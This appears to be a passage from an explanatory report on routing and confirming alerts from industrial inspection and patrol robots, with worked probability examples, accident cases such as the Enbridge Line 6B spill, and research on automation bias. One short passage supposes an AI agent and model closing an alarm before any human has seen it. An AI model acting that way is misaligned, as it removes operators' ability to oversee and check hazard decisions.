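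According to Boston Dynamics, all active alerts stay on Orbit's site map until someone reviews and clears them. *About Orbit* describes no time limit for acknowledging an alert and no second recipient, so an unanswered alert can stay there all weekend. A plant that wants escalation has to build it with other software.

Users can clear alerts one at a time or in batches for each inspection. Boston Dynamics suggests clearing alerts once someone has taken appropriate action, such as opening a work order. This keeps the map tidy, but a leak remains until a technician repairs it, so in the scheme above the alert has been acted on but not yet closed. Clearing a batch also makes it easy to dismiss the one reading that differed from the rest.

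Orbit can notify people by email as well as on screen. Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics announces Orbit robot fleet management software, Spot enhancements* reports that users can customise the emails by urgency and by which staff need them. Release 5.0 added access levels based on each user's role, according to The Robot Report. But ten people may have access to the compressor's alerts without any of them being responsible for answering the next one.

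For more elaborate alerts, Orbit has webhooks, which automatically send a message to another program when something happens. One kind is sent whenever the robot completes an action, and another when a completed action has produced an abnormal result. A plant could use the abnormal-result messages to start a phone call and a timer, and the routine messages as the basis for warnings about missed checks. Something as simple as an expired security certificate could stop every phone call, because by default Orbit does not send messages to a secure server whose certificate is invalid.

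Orbit can also create work orders in a plant's maintenance system, either at a user's request or automatically when an alert occurs. The feature is off until an administrator sets it up. Orbit checks the maintenance system for updates periodically, so its copy of a work order's status may be out of date.

In the documentation's example, an acoustic inspection finds a leak with a severity of 4, which is critical on the scale in Boston Dynamics' protocol reference. The resulting work order still has the priority "Medium", because the template fills that field with a fixed default instead of using the severity. Anyone who copied the template unchanged would send every leak to the planner as medium priority.

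The sample alert also has a reading from 31 July 2025 in a record created on 30 September. This is only sample data, but real readings can arrive late too. The escalation clock should therefore start at the time of the reading. If it starts when the software creates the record, an old leak looks new and people appear to have more time to decide than they do.

Boston Dynamics still classes its programming interfaces for alerts, webhooks and work orders as experimental and says they may change between releases, so plants that build on them need to retest after updates. Boston Dynamics' *Exploring Spot & Orbit 5.2* (2026) says automated work orders will need no programming in release 5.2, but somebody will still have to choose their priority.

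### When an alert doesn't fit the form

Automatic alert routing works best if every alert has the same format, with separate fields for location and severity. A vision-language model produces free text, so software has to convert its answer into that format and handle any case where the conversion fails.

In *Harness Robotic OS*, Yan, Heng and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged robot that patrols a housing estate for the property company Country Garden Services. It looks for hazards such as blocked fire passages, standing water and exposed wiring. Software converts a model's description of each picture into a record with a category, severity, evidence, location and recommended review action. Only records that fit this format go to DingTalk or Feishu, two Chinese workplace chat tools, where staff review them and arrange the work.

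The format keeps vague messages from reaching staff and always shows the reviewer where to look. For accepted events, the system also stores the original picture, the model's full response and the delivery status. Staff corrections go beside the original result instead of replacing it, so someone can later work out what went wrong.

Yan and colleagues don't explain what happens to records that fail the test. A rejected record might be nonsense, but it might also correctly describe exposed wiring and omit only the location. Records of unusual hazards are probably more likely to fail, because some hazards, such as a resident lying injured on a path, don't fit any obvious category on the list. If the software discards such records, nobody is alerted to a hazard that the model detected. It would be better to run the model again and, if the new record also fails, send the picture to a person with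 a note that the software could not classify it. The results should also include the share of records rejected.

The reported 99% success rate measures whether alarms were delivered, not whether anyone read them. The paper doesn't give the number of alarms or a time limit for reviewing them. Losses at each step also compound. The system detected 88% of standing water. If the format check rejected 5% of those detections (an invented figure) and 99% of the rest were delivered, staff would receive alerts for about 83% of the puddles.

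Yan and colleagues report an overall miss rate below 5%, but their robot detected between 85% and 95% of each of five kinds of hazard, so it missed between 5% and 15% of each. The overall figure therefore can't be the average of those five miss rates. It may count something else, such as misses as a share of all pictures.

### Simulated calls and sirens

A robot that phones for help itself could skip several escalation tiers. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small indoor robot, built at New York University, that matches its response to the hazard. It sounds a siren and sends a notification for a firearm, gives a spoken warning and sends an alert for a fight, and reports a spill and takes a detour. For the patrol tests, the team placed large printed pictures along the robot's route and simulated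 the phone calls, emails and sirens.

The headline results measure quite different things:

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 114 of 125 responses correct (91.2%) | Whether the software's response matched the label that people had given the scene |
| 6 seconds on average, 25 at most | The time from taking the picture to producing a classification |
| All simulated calls, emails and sirens worked | Whether a detection started the next program |
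| 22 of 30 people preferred the robot with detection | How people felt about the robot |

None of these results measures human response, because nobody received the calls. The abstract attributes the 91.2% to user studies with 30 people, but the figure comes from the 125 trials. The survey covered feelings of safety and confidence, which matter for acceptance, but people can feel safer beside a robot even when it misses hazards.

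The pictures filled most of the robot's view and set off the detector reliably, so they suited a test of what happens after detection but made detection look easier than it is. In a separate, harder test on 196 images, the system recognised 82 of 97 hazards and wrongly flagged 20 of 99 harmless scenes, an accuracy of 82%. At those error rates, the robot in the earlier worked example would raise about 240 false alerts a day and only about 1 alert in 480 would be real, so no police force would want the robot to call it directly.

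Sotomi and colleagues also chose a risky default. The software searches the model's description for keywords such as "firearms" and treats the scene as normal if it finds none, so a correct description that doesn't use those keywords produces no alert. Boston Dynamics' rule for unknown severity is a safer default.

### Remote specialists and the Huntington Park button

Having trained people review alerts first can keep false ones from reaching the police. Cobalt, which supplies security robots for offices and warehouses, uses remote operators for this. If a robot finds someone in the building at night, the operator works out whether it is an intruder or an employee working late. Cobalt AI's *Human-in-the-Loop Robotics Demonstrates the Power of Partnership* argues that the emergency services also get a better explanation of a real threat from a person than from a stream of data.

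The argument is reasonable, particularly for sites where nobody is awake overnight, but Cobalt gives no response times and no figures for how often its operators are right. A remote centre also adds a step to the alert's path. Its operators must know whom to call at each site and have an agreement with those people, or even an alert they have judged correctly will go no further.

In Huntington Park, California, a robot went on patrol before its operators had such an agreement. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 77* dates the case to 4 October 2019, and most accounts go back to NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019). When a fight broke out in the car park of a public park, a bystander, Cogo Guebara, reportedly pressed the emergency button on a Knightscope K5, a patrol robot with the word "police" on its body. According to Gizmodo, she pressed it several times, but the robot only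 asked her to step aside and continued along its route, occasionally telling people to keep the park clean.

Accounts differ on who then called 911, the American emergency number. Business Insider says it was the woman who had pressed the button, while Gizmodo says only that someone had to call. Gizmodo adds that a woman with a bleeding cut on her head left on a stretcher fifteen minutes later.

The city's police chief told NBC News that the department was still testing the robot and that the button called Knightscope's headquarters. According to Futurism, the robot had been patrolling since June, and the calls would continue to go to Knightscope until the police had worked out how to handle them. Even if someone at Knightscope had answered immediately, they would have had to pass the call to the police.

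The button may have worked as its makers had set it up. A better hazard detector would have made no difference, because Guebara had already identified the hazard. She needed to know within seconds whether the police had her call, so that she could phone them if they didn't. Until the police were ready to take calls from the button, a cover over it and a sign telling people to dial 911 would have served her better.

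## How a hazard is confirmed

Cogo Guebara could see the fight in Huntington Park for herself. A control-room operator usually has only a picture or a number from somewhere out of sight, and needs more evidence to tell whether an alert is real. There are four main ways to get it, listed here roughly from the cheapest to the most certain:

| Means | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
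| Review the stored image and its history | The software misjudged a good picture | Anything wrong with the picture or outside it |
| Take another reading with the robot | Glare, a bad angle, or a passing cause such as a truck's exhaust | A faulty sensor, if the robot uses the same one again |
| Compare with fixed instruments | A fault in the robot's sensor | Hazards that the instruments can't reach or measure |
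| Send someone to look | Most mistakes about the cause | A hazard that comes and goes, or one that the visitor can't detect |

The order is only approximate. An operator can often look up the pressure in a pipe faster than a robot can walk back to it.

### Looking at the picture again

A person can dismiss some alerts from the stored image alone, for example when a reported puddle is clearly a shadow. Older images of the same spot also help. A stain that appears in every image since March is probably not a new leak, though it may be an old one that nobody has fixed.

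A reviewer sees only what the camera recorded. Glare that hides a gauge's needle from the software also hides it from the reviewer, and a picture taken 40 minutes ago doesn't show the valve as it is now. When the reviewer can't tell from the picture whether the hazard is real, they should record the alert as unresolved rather than false.

Kim, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested whether software can help people find cracks in images of concrete, for use in inspecting nuclear facilities. Six people each drove a small wheeled robot by remote control and counted the cracks in printed pictures of concrete on the walls of an arena. Each person did two three-minute trials, one with plain video and one in which a detection model drew boxes around suspected cracks for them to confirm or reject.

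Average accuracy rose from 60% without the boxes to 90% with them. On a scale from 0 to 10, mental demand fell from 7.8 to 3.2 and effort from 7.2 to 4.5. Frustration barely changed (5.0 and 4.8), which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to false boxes and a lag in the display. They ran no statistical tests, but all six people did better with the boxes. If the boxes made no difference, that would happen by chance about 1 time in 64.

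Participants reported a total number of cracks, so a missed crack and a clean surface counted as a crack could cancel out. The results therefore don't show how often people accepted a false box. The participants also had to steer while they searched, and the boxes may help less when someone reviews still images at a desk.

### What a second check is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of another check most simply in terms of odds:

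odds after an abnormal result = odds before × (share of hazards flagged ÷ share of normal checks flagged)

In the worked example, the software flags 95% of hazards and 2% of normal checks, so an abnormal result multiplies the odds of a hazard by 47.5. The odds start at 1 to 1,999, and the first abnormal result raises them to about 1 to 42, which matches the 2.3% of alerts that were real. If a second check is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first check's, another abnormal result raises the odds to 1.13 to 1, or about 53%.

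The operator would then receive about one alert a day instead of 25. But the second check wrongly clears 5% of the real hazards that the first one found. The two checks together detect 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of real hazards, so the share missed rises from 5% to 9.75%. For one robot, that means about 21 missed hazards a year instead of 11.

Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on what happens to the alerts it clears. About 0.12% of them are real, slightly above the 0.1% threshold for sending an alert when a false alert costs $20 and a missed hazard costs $20,000. Deleting them would save about $470 a day in operators' time but add about $570 a day in losses from missed hazards. It would be better to use the second check to sort the queue, so that people first see the results both checks found abnormal, then look through the others when they have time.

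All of this assumes that mistakes are independent, but the mistakes in two runs of the same model on the same photograph are far from independent. If the model wrongly classified a shadow as water the first time, it will probably do so again. A repeat run removes only the random variation in the model's answers. The table illustrates how much this matters, using invented percentages for repeated and confirmed alerts in every row except the first.

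| Second check | False alerts it repeats | Real alerts it confirms | Positive predictive value | Hazards missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 2% | 95% | 53% | 9.75% |
| Different sensor | 10% | 95% | 18% | 9.75% |
| Same model, new photograph | 50% | 97% | 4.4% | 7.9% |
| Same model, same photograph | 90% | 99% | 2.5% | 6% |

Even if the second check uses a different sensor, it loses most of its benefit if it repeats 1 in 10 of the first check's false alerts. A plant can measure its own rate by running the second check on a few hundred past false alerts and counting how many it flags again.

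Boston Dynamics' contract says that AI results "should be independently verified". A temperature reading, or a person who looks at the scene without first seeing the model's answer, comes much closer to meeting that requirement than asking the model the same question twice.

### Sending a robot to look

A robot can take a second reading itself, from another angle or with another sensor. If its gas sensor registers methane beside a flange, it might listen for the leak with its acoustic imager, then measure again from the other side. If it no longer detects methane ten minutes later, that suggests a temporary cause, though some leaks are intermittent. Repeating a measurement with the same sensor confirms very little if that sensor is badly calibrated.

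The first warning may also come from a plant instrument, which the robot then confirms. Offshore reports that Yokogawa and ANYbotics are connecting their software so that an instrument alarm can start a robot mission. The companies have completed several onshore trials with customers and are planning an offshore one. Boston Dynamics has similar plans for release 5.2 of Orbit, in which AI agents (programs that choose and carry out steps towards a goal) can dispatch Spot.

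The robot may have a picture ready by the time the operator opens the alarm. But if an AI agent chooses the mission and a model judges the picture, the system could close an alarm before anyone has looked at it. The operator should at least see the original alarm next to the robot's result.

Extra missions also take time from the planned rounds. If the robot in the worked example spent ten minutes rechecking each of its own alerts, it would need about four hours a day, almost all of it for false alerts. A robot sent towards a possible gas leak must also be unable to ignite the gas, which means many sites would need an explosion-protected model.

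### Comparing with fixed instruments

Fixed instruments are useful because they don't share the robot's faults. If the robot reports a carbon dioxide leak at a pump just as the pipe's pressure starts to fall, the two readings strongly support each other.

A normal reading from a fixed gas detector is much weaker evidence against a leak. In the British offshore records that Hilditch and McNay analysed, the fixed systems missed 48.5% of releases. Suppose a robot's reading has left the operator thinking that a leak is as likely as not, and the fixed detectors register nothing. Assuming that they never raise a false alarm, the probability of a leak is now:

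(0.5 × 0.485) ÷ (0.5 × 0.485 + 0.5 × 1) = 33%

A one-in-three chance of a gas leak is still far too high to dismiss. The fixed systems missed 36.2% of major releases, so even for those the probability would fall only to 27%.

### Voting between gas detectors

Fixed detectors can also confirm a leak without an operator. *Fire and Gas Detection Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that a major gas leak calls for an immediate shutdown, but reflected light or a bad measurement can set off a single detector. An unnecessary shutdown or release of firefighting water can itself be dangerous, so engineers install several detectors in an area and require a certain number to agree. For gas, the Norwegian safety guideline NORSOK S-001 normally requires two detectors to agree where there are three or more, and six before the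 system drenches an area with water.

Two-out-of-three voting has an advantage over a simple second check. With the accuracy from the worked example and independent mistakes, the possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Hazards missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Two detectors, both must respond | 9.75% | 0.04% | 53% |
| Two detectors, either is enough | 0.25% | 4% | 1.2% |
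| Three detectors, any two must respond | 0.7% | 0.12% | 30% |

With two detectors, a plant has to choose between more missed hazards and more false alarms. A third detector reduces both, because one failed detector can't cause or prevent a shutdown on its own.

A real gas cloud may not reach every detector. If a small plume has only a 30% chance of reaching each of three detectors, at least one responds 66% of the time, but at least two respond only 22% of the time. Voting would then leave most of these leaks unconfirmed, which may be one reason HSE's *Fixed flammable gas detector systems on offshore installations* tells inspectors to consider the voting arrangement when they assess a system. Lundteigen recommends mixing types of detector. An acoustic detector can detect a high-pressure leak even when the wind carries the gas away from the others, although it can't identify the gas.

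The Norwegian guideline also separates an alarm from a confirmed detection by the amount of gas. In a process area, its examples put the low alarm at 20% of the lower explosive limit and confirmed detection at 30%. The low alarm prompts an inspection of the area, while confirmed detection automatically shuts down the plant, cuts power to possible ignition sources and starts the fire pumps. A robot could be most useful after the low alarm but before the automatic shutdown. According to Lundteigen, however, a fast leak may leave almost no time between the two.

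### Going to the site

Someone who visits the site can notice causes that nobody thought to measure. An engineer at Elimpus, a company that monitors electrical substations, described a vibration reading that was accurate but came from roadworks nearby. It took a visit to explain the reading, because rechecking the sensor would only have shown that it worked.

Visits can also produce false reassurance. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes an example in its accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). On the evening of 25 July 2010, firefighters in Marshall, Michigan, looked for the source of a strong smell that a resident thought was natural gas or crude oil. The dispatcher had told them to expect natural gas. They searched with a combustible gas indicator, detected nothing and left after less than an hour and a half.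 A broken pipeline had been spilling oil nearby since before they arrived, but according to the NTSB, their instrument probably wouldn't have detected it unless they were very close.

The visit made matters worse because when seven more people called 911 about the smell over the following hours, the operators told them that the fire department had already investigated. A report from the site should therefore include where the visitor went, what instrument they used and what it can detect. A report of "no combustible gas at these four buildings" would not have ruled out an oil leak.

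### Working out the cause with an AI model

An abnormal reading sometimes comes from a fault in the robot itself, which the operator then has to diagnose. Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues built a system called AURA for this, described in *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (2025). A simulated copy of an underwater robot receives the same commands as the real one, and the software raises an alert when their behaviour differs by more than normal variation would explain.

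The smaller of two language models then describes the problem in words, for instance that the robot is heading 35 degrees when it should be heading 2. The larger one looks up technical sources, suggests causes and discusses them with the operator, who can add facts missing from the sensor data. Neither model can control the robot. Once the operator accepts a diagnosis, AURA stores the case, so the next time the compass is far off, the first description may already suggest magnetic interference.

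Buchholz and colleagues tested AURA on a small robot in a water tank. They pushed or obstructed it to create three kinds of fault, with five trials of each:

| | No stored cases | Five stored cases |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of dialogue before a diagnosis | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Specificity of the first description, out of 5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

One expert gave all the specificity scores. The new faults differed in detail from the stored ones but were of the same three kinds, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a new cause produces familiar symptoms. A short dialogue could then be a bad sign. If the last three compass errors came from magnetic interference, an operator may accept that explanation after two turns when the compass is actually failing.

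Buchholz and colleagues argue that no single wrong case can dominate, because the software searches all the stored cases for similar ones. With only five cases, though, a wrong one could easily be the closest match. The operator's approval is supposed to keep wrong cases out, but it can't if the operator and the model are biased towards the same familiar explanation.

### Seventeen hours on Line 6B

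A familiar explanation was also central to the Marshall spill. The pipeline, Line 6B, belonged to the Canadian company Enbridge, whose staff ran it from a control centre in Edmonton. It broke during the last minute of a planned shutdown, and several alarms appeared almost at once. Within five minutes, staff also received a leak alarm, which is based on a comparison of the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it.

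The analyst who reviewed leak alarms attributed this one to column separation, a bubble of vapour that forms where oil doesn't completely fill the pipe. Line 6B had had three such episodes in the previous 12 months, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*. But column separation usually occurs where the height of the pipe changes, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. The leak alarm soon cleared, as it always does once oil stops flowing, and the operators stopped worrying.

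| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 5:58 p.m. | The pipeline breaks |
| 9:25 p.m. | A resident calls 911 about the smell |
| Monday, 4:04 a.m. | Staff restart the line and pump for about an hour |
| 7:20 a.m. | Staff restart it again and pump for about half an hour |
| 10:16 a.m. | A regional manager sees no need to send anyone to walk the line |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker phones Enbridge about oil in a creek |
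| 11:18 a.m. | Staff close the valves on both sides of the break |

The line released about 843,000 gallons of oil, 81% of it during the two restarts. During the first restart, staff pumped in oil at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after an hour the terminal at the far end had received only 71,000 gallons. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking." The analyst called the alarms false, and a supervisor approved the second restart.

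Enbridge required staff to shut the line down if they couldn't explain abnormal conditions within ten minutes. The company had adopted this rule after a spill in 1991, when staff also blamed column separation and kept pumping for more than an hour. In 2010 a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill the line, and one operator told the NTSB that people had become used to exceeding ten minutes.

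The approved procedure also required field staff to check for a leak before a restart. At the reported flow rate, ten minutes of pumping would have added about 66,000 gallons. If staff had stopped the line after those ten minutes and someone had found the oil, the spill would have been more than 70% smaller.

Nobody at the control centre asked anyone near Marshall to look. The regional manager reasoned that somebody would have noticed a rupture in such good weather and phoned. People had noticed, but they called 911, and the operators didn't contact Enbridge. The lack of calls to the control centre would have been good evidence against a leak only if leaks reliably led to such calls. The NTSB criticised Enbridge's procedures for not requiring staff to rule out a leak first in every case.

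In the staff's defence, a pipeline safety expert told Inside Climate News that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. That was a general estimate, not a count for Line 6B, where the NTSB found that such alarms were rare. But even a 1% chance of a leak was enough to justify keeping the line shut. The clean-up had cost more than $767 million by 2012. Suppose that waiting for someone to walk the line would have cost $1 million (an invented figure) and, if there was a leak, saved half of the clean-up cost. Restarting without a check would then have made sense only if the probability of a leak was below about 0.26%.

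### How much proof an action needs

Enbridge's staff treated the leak as the claim that needed proof and restarted the line when they didn't have it. The ten-minute rule puts the burden the other way round, so that the line stays shut until someone has ruled out a leak. Which is right depends on the cost of delay. The threshold for *p*, the probability that the hazard is real, follows from the same rule as the threshold for sending an alert. The loss from waiting replaces the cost of a missed hazard, and the cost of acting needlessly replaces the cost of a false alert. The result is different for each action, even when the alert is the same. Take a gas reading beside a compressor that would take ten minutes to confirm, again with invented costs:

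| Action before confirmation | Cost if there is no leak | Act if *p* is above, when waiting costs $10,000 | Act if *p* is above, when waiting costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the area | $100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Stop the compressor | $10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| Shut down the plant | $200,000 | 95% | 17% |

With the smaller loss, one alert is enough to justify clearing the area, even though it puts the probability of a real hazard at only 2.3%. An independent second reading raises the probability to 53%, which just about justifies stopping the compressor, and a third raises it to 98%, which would justify shutting down the plant. With the larger loss, the first alert is enough to justify stopping the compressor. An operator can therefore start with the cheap precautions while the evidence comes in, rather than having to choose between believing an alert and ignoring it.

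A longer wait also lowers the threshold. If confirmation takes 30 minutes instead of 10 and the loss triples from $10,000 to $30,000, the operator should stop the compressor at 25% instead of 50%. An unstaffed site such as Northern Lights, half an hour from its control room, should therefore act on weaker evidence than a plant where someone can walk over to check. But if a bearing will last for weeks, waiting a day costs almost nothing, so the operator can wait for strong evidence before stopping the machine.

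A claim that equipment is safe to touch needs the strongest evidence, because a mistake could kill the person who opens it, while a false report of danger only delays the job. Before technicians open a pump, they isolate it by closing its valves and cutting its power, then lock and tag the controls so that nobody can restart it. Yokogawa told Offshore that it is exploring the use of robots to verify such isolations and send the result to the system that issues work permits. A photograph could catch some mistakes by showing whether a padlock is on the right valve, but it can't show that the valve seals or that no pressure remains in the pump. A technician still has to test for pressure and power at the pump itself.

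## Errors people make when they confirm alerts

Enbridge's staff dismissed a real alarm. A person who reviews a robot's alerts can also accept a false one, or miss a hazard because the software didn't flag it. Psychologists have studied these errors for decades, but no experiment appears to have tested operators of inspection robots. The evidence comes mostly from radiologists, airport screeners and students in simulators.

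### Ignoring alerts that are usually false

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into a stopped train near Fort Totten station because a faulty track circuit had failed to detect it. The control system alerted dispatchers to faulty circuits about 8,000 times a week. The NTSB, which investigated the collision, concluded that the dispatchers would have become thoroughly desensitised to these alerts.

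The *cry-wolf effect* occurs when people have seen so many false alerts that they respond more slowly to the next one or stop responding at all. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote the classic work on it, and researchers still cite him, including in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, published in March 2026.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how 138 students responded to alarms while working on a demanding task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, a habit known as probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

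Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones without looking. If a quarter of the alarms are true and a student answers a random quarter of them, the student misses three-quarters of the real ones. In the worked example, where 2.3% of alerts are real, an operator who matched would open about 1 alert in 43. The robot would report 4 real hazards a week, and the operator would open an alert about one of them roughly every 11 weeks. The 2.3% rate is far below the range Bliss and colleagues tested, and a real operator can often judge a picture at a glance, so the 11-week figure only illustrates how bad things could get.

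Response rates don't always follow reliability. In the second experiment of the 2026 driving study, participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. In simulator experiments cited in the study, drivers also complied at similar rates despite different rates of false alarms. This may be because drivers can look at the road, whereas a control-room operator can't see the pump.

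### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

*Compliance* means acting when the system raises an alert, and *reliance* means doing other work when there is no alert. An operator with low compliance leaves alerts unopened, while one with low reliance keeps checking pictures that the software has already cleared.

In theory, false alerts should reduce compliance, because operators learn from each one that responding is a waste of time. Missed hazards should reduce reliance, because operators can no longer assume that all is well when the robot is silent. If compliance and reliance were fully separate, a plant could accept more false alerts and lose only compliance.

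Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared how 32 students monitored a gauge with different alarms or with none. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching the gauge, which took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alerts. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alerts but missed 32 of the failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

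The students whose alarm gave false alerts but never missed a failure tracked the ball clearly worse than the group with the perfect alarm, even before any alert. This suggests that they were checking the gauge, although they could safely have concentrated on the joystick until the alarm sounded. False alerts had damaged reliance as well as compliance. Misses did not appear to damage compliance, since the fourth group, whose alarm missed failures, acted on every alert it received.

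Despite the false alerts, students still acted on 93% of the real ones. They acted on 35% of the false ones, so they were evidently checking. But overall they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than the students who had no alarm.

With only eight students in each group, small differences mean little, but earlier drone simulations suggest the same pattern. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eye movements in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. According to Dixon and colleagues' summary, frequent false alerts drew the pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks. Later results differ on how separate compliance and reliance are. Misses sometimes weaken compliance slightly too, but false alerts weaken reliance even when an alarm's error rates are much less extreme than in the 2006 experiment.

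The students saw the screen flash green or red after each trial, so they learned about every miss. A robot operator usually discovers a false alert within minutes but may not hear about a missed hazard for weeks, if at all. Operators are therefore likely to trust alerts too little and to rely too much on the robot when it reports nothing, particularly if they rarely hear what technicians find on their own rounds.

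### Accepting a wrong verdict

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's verdict instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to an *omission error*, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, or a *commission error*, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. *Complacency*, a related term, is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

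In *Automation*, Skitka measured both errors in 80 students flying simulated flights. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Students with the aid knew it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

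Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it failed to announce, or 41%. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events, or 3%. The aid also gave 6 wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of the students followed all 6, and only one followed none.

Too much faith in the aid can't fully explain this. The students obeyed it even though they believed, on average, that its instructions were right only about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%.

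An operator can accept a wrong verdict because they didn't look at the other evidence, gave it too little weight, or looked at it without taking it in. Showing the pressure reading next to the robot's picture helps an operator who wouldn't have looked it up, but it does much less for one who sees that the pressure is normal and decides the software must be right.

Experience gives limited protection against wrong recommendations. When mammography software made them, radiologists at every level of experience became less accurate. Difficult cases may also make people depend more on the machine. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) explains that people may defer to an aid on a hard task even when they would judge better alone. But the aid makes more visible mistakes on hard tasks, which can reduce trust in it.

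Researchers haven't yet established whether these findings hold for people who review a vision-language model's answers about industrial equipment. The crack-detection experiment by Kim and colleagues comes fairly close, but it used a detection model and didn't measure how often people accepted a false box. An obvious mistake in a vision-language model's explanation might make reviewers more likely to reject its answer, but a fluent explanation, like the reasoning Orbit displays, might make a wrong answer more convincing. Until someone tests this, a plant should assume that its reviewers are about as prone to automation bias as Skitka's students.

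### Missing hazards because they are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

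People seem to make these errors mainly because they get used to answering "nothing there". *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, searchers need more evidence before they report one, decide sooner that there is none, and look at fewer of the objects in each image. They also raise fewer false alarms, so a manager who monitors only false alarms may think the searchers have improved.

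Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed only these 100 cases in a separate session. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, they missed 12% of the cancers in that session, while 30% of the same cancers had gone unnoticed in the clinic. The two settings may have differed in other ways, such as interruptions, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

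People miss very rare targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

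In the worked example, 2.3% of alerts are real, which is close to the 2% rate at which baggage searchers already detect fewer targets. Only about 1 in 39,000 of the checks that the software passed as normal contains a hazard, which is more than 50 times rarer than the 0.15% limit in the luggage game. Looking through thousands of "normal" photographs for missed hazards is almost the hardest version of this task.

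### Long watches and fading field knowledge

Attention also declines the longer a person watches for something that seldom happens, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Most experiments on it use brief signals that are gone if the observer looks away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in a screening task, the image stays on view until the person moves on. Reviewing a queue of inspection photographs is therefore more like a radiologist's work, whereas watching live video for an intermittent puff of steam is more like the task in most of the experiments.

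The unaided students in Skitka's study stayed alert through eight flights totaling about 67 minutes, but they had an event to deal with every 40 seconds. A plant can't use their low miss rate to predict how an operator will perform at 4 a.m. after three hours without a real hazard.

Field knowledge disappears much more slowly. Someone who has spent years beside a compressor may know that it hisses whenever a certain valve opens, or that the brown stain beneath it is old. If the robot takes over the rounds, new operators never learn these things, and experienced ones retire or forget them. Reviewers without this knowledge have less reason to disagree with the software and are less likely to be right when they do.

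This loss is hard to study because an experiment would have to follow operators for years while the plant and its staff also changed. A plant could start by giving 50 old alerts with known causes to technicians who still walk the site and to operators who only see it on screen. If the technicians do clearly better, their knowledge is worth preserving. The comparison would take each person an hour or two.

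### Remedies and their costs

Graded alerts show how likely each one is to be real, so that an operator knows which to open first. In the bell-curve model of the worked example, the plant could replace the single limit of 2.05 standard deviations with two grades:

| Grade | Standard deviations above normal | Alerts a day | Real alerts a year | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Above 3 | 2 | 166 | 22% |
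| Possible | 2.05 to 3 | 23 | 42 | 0.5% |

An operator who opened alerts in proportion to their chance of being real, as most students in the Bliss experiment did, would open about 37 real alerts a year if alerts had two grades, but only 5 if they had one. These figures are calculated, not measured in a trial on operators. With two grades, the operator would open almost none of the "possible" alerts, which include a fifth of the real ones. The plant therefore needs a deadline for reviewing that group, and it has to keep checking that the stated probabilities are right.

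Another remedy is to have people judge an image before they see the software's result. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) compared ways of showing people software's marks on mammograms. People missed 21% of cancers in a "confirm" mode, where they used the marks to check their own search, and 32% in an "interactive" mode. Judging first therefore seems to reduce misses, although different people took part in the two conditions. It doesn't seem to stop people from accepting false marks, because wrong marks led to extra false alarms in both modes.

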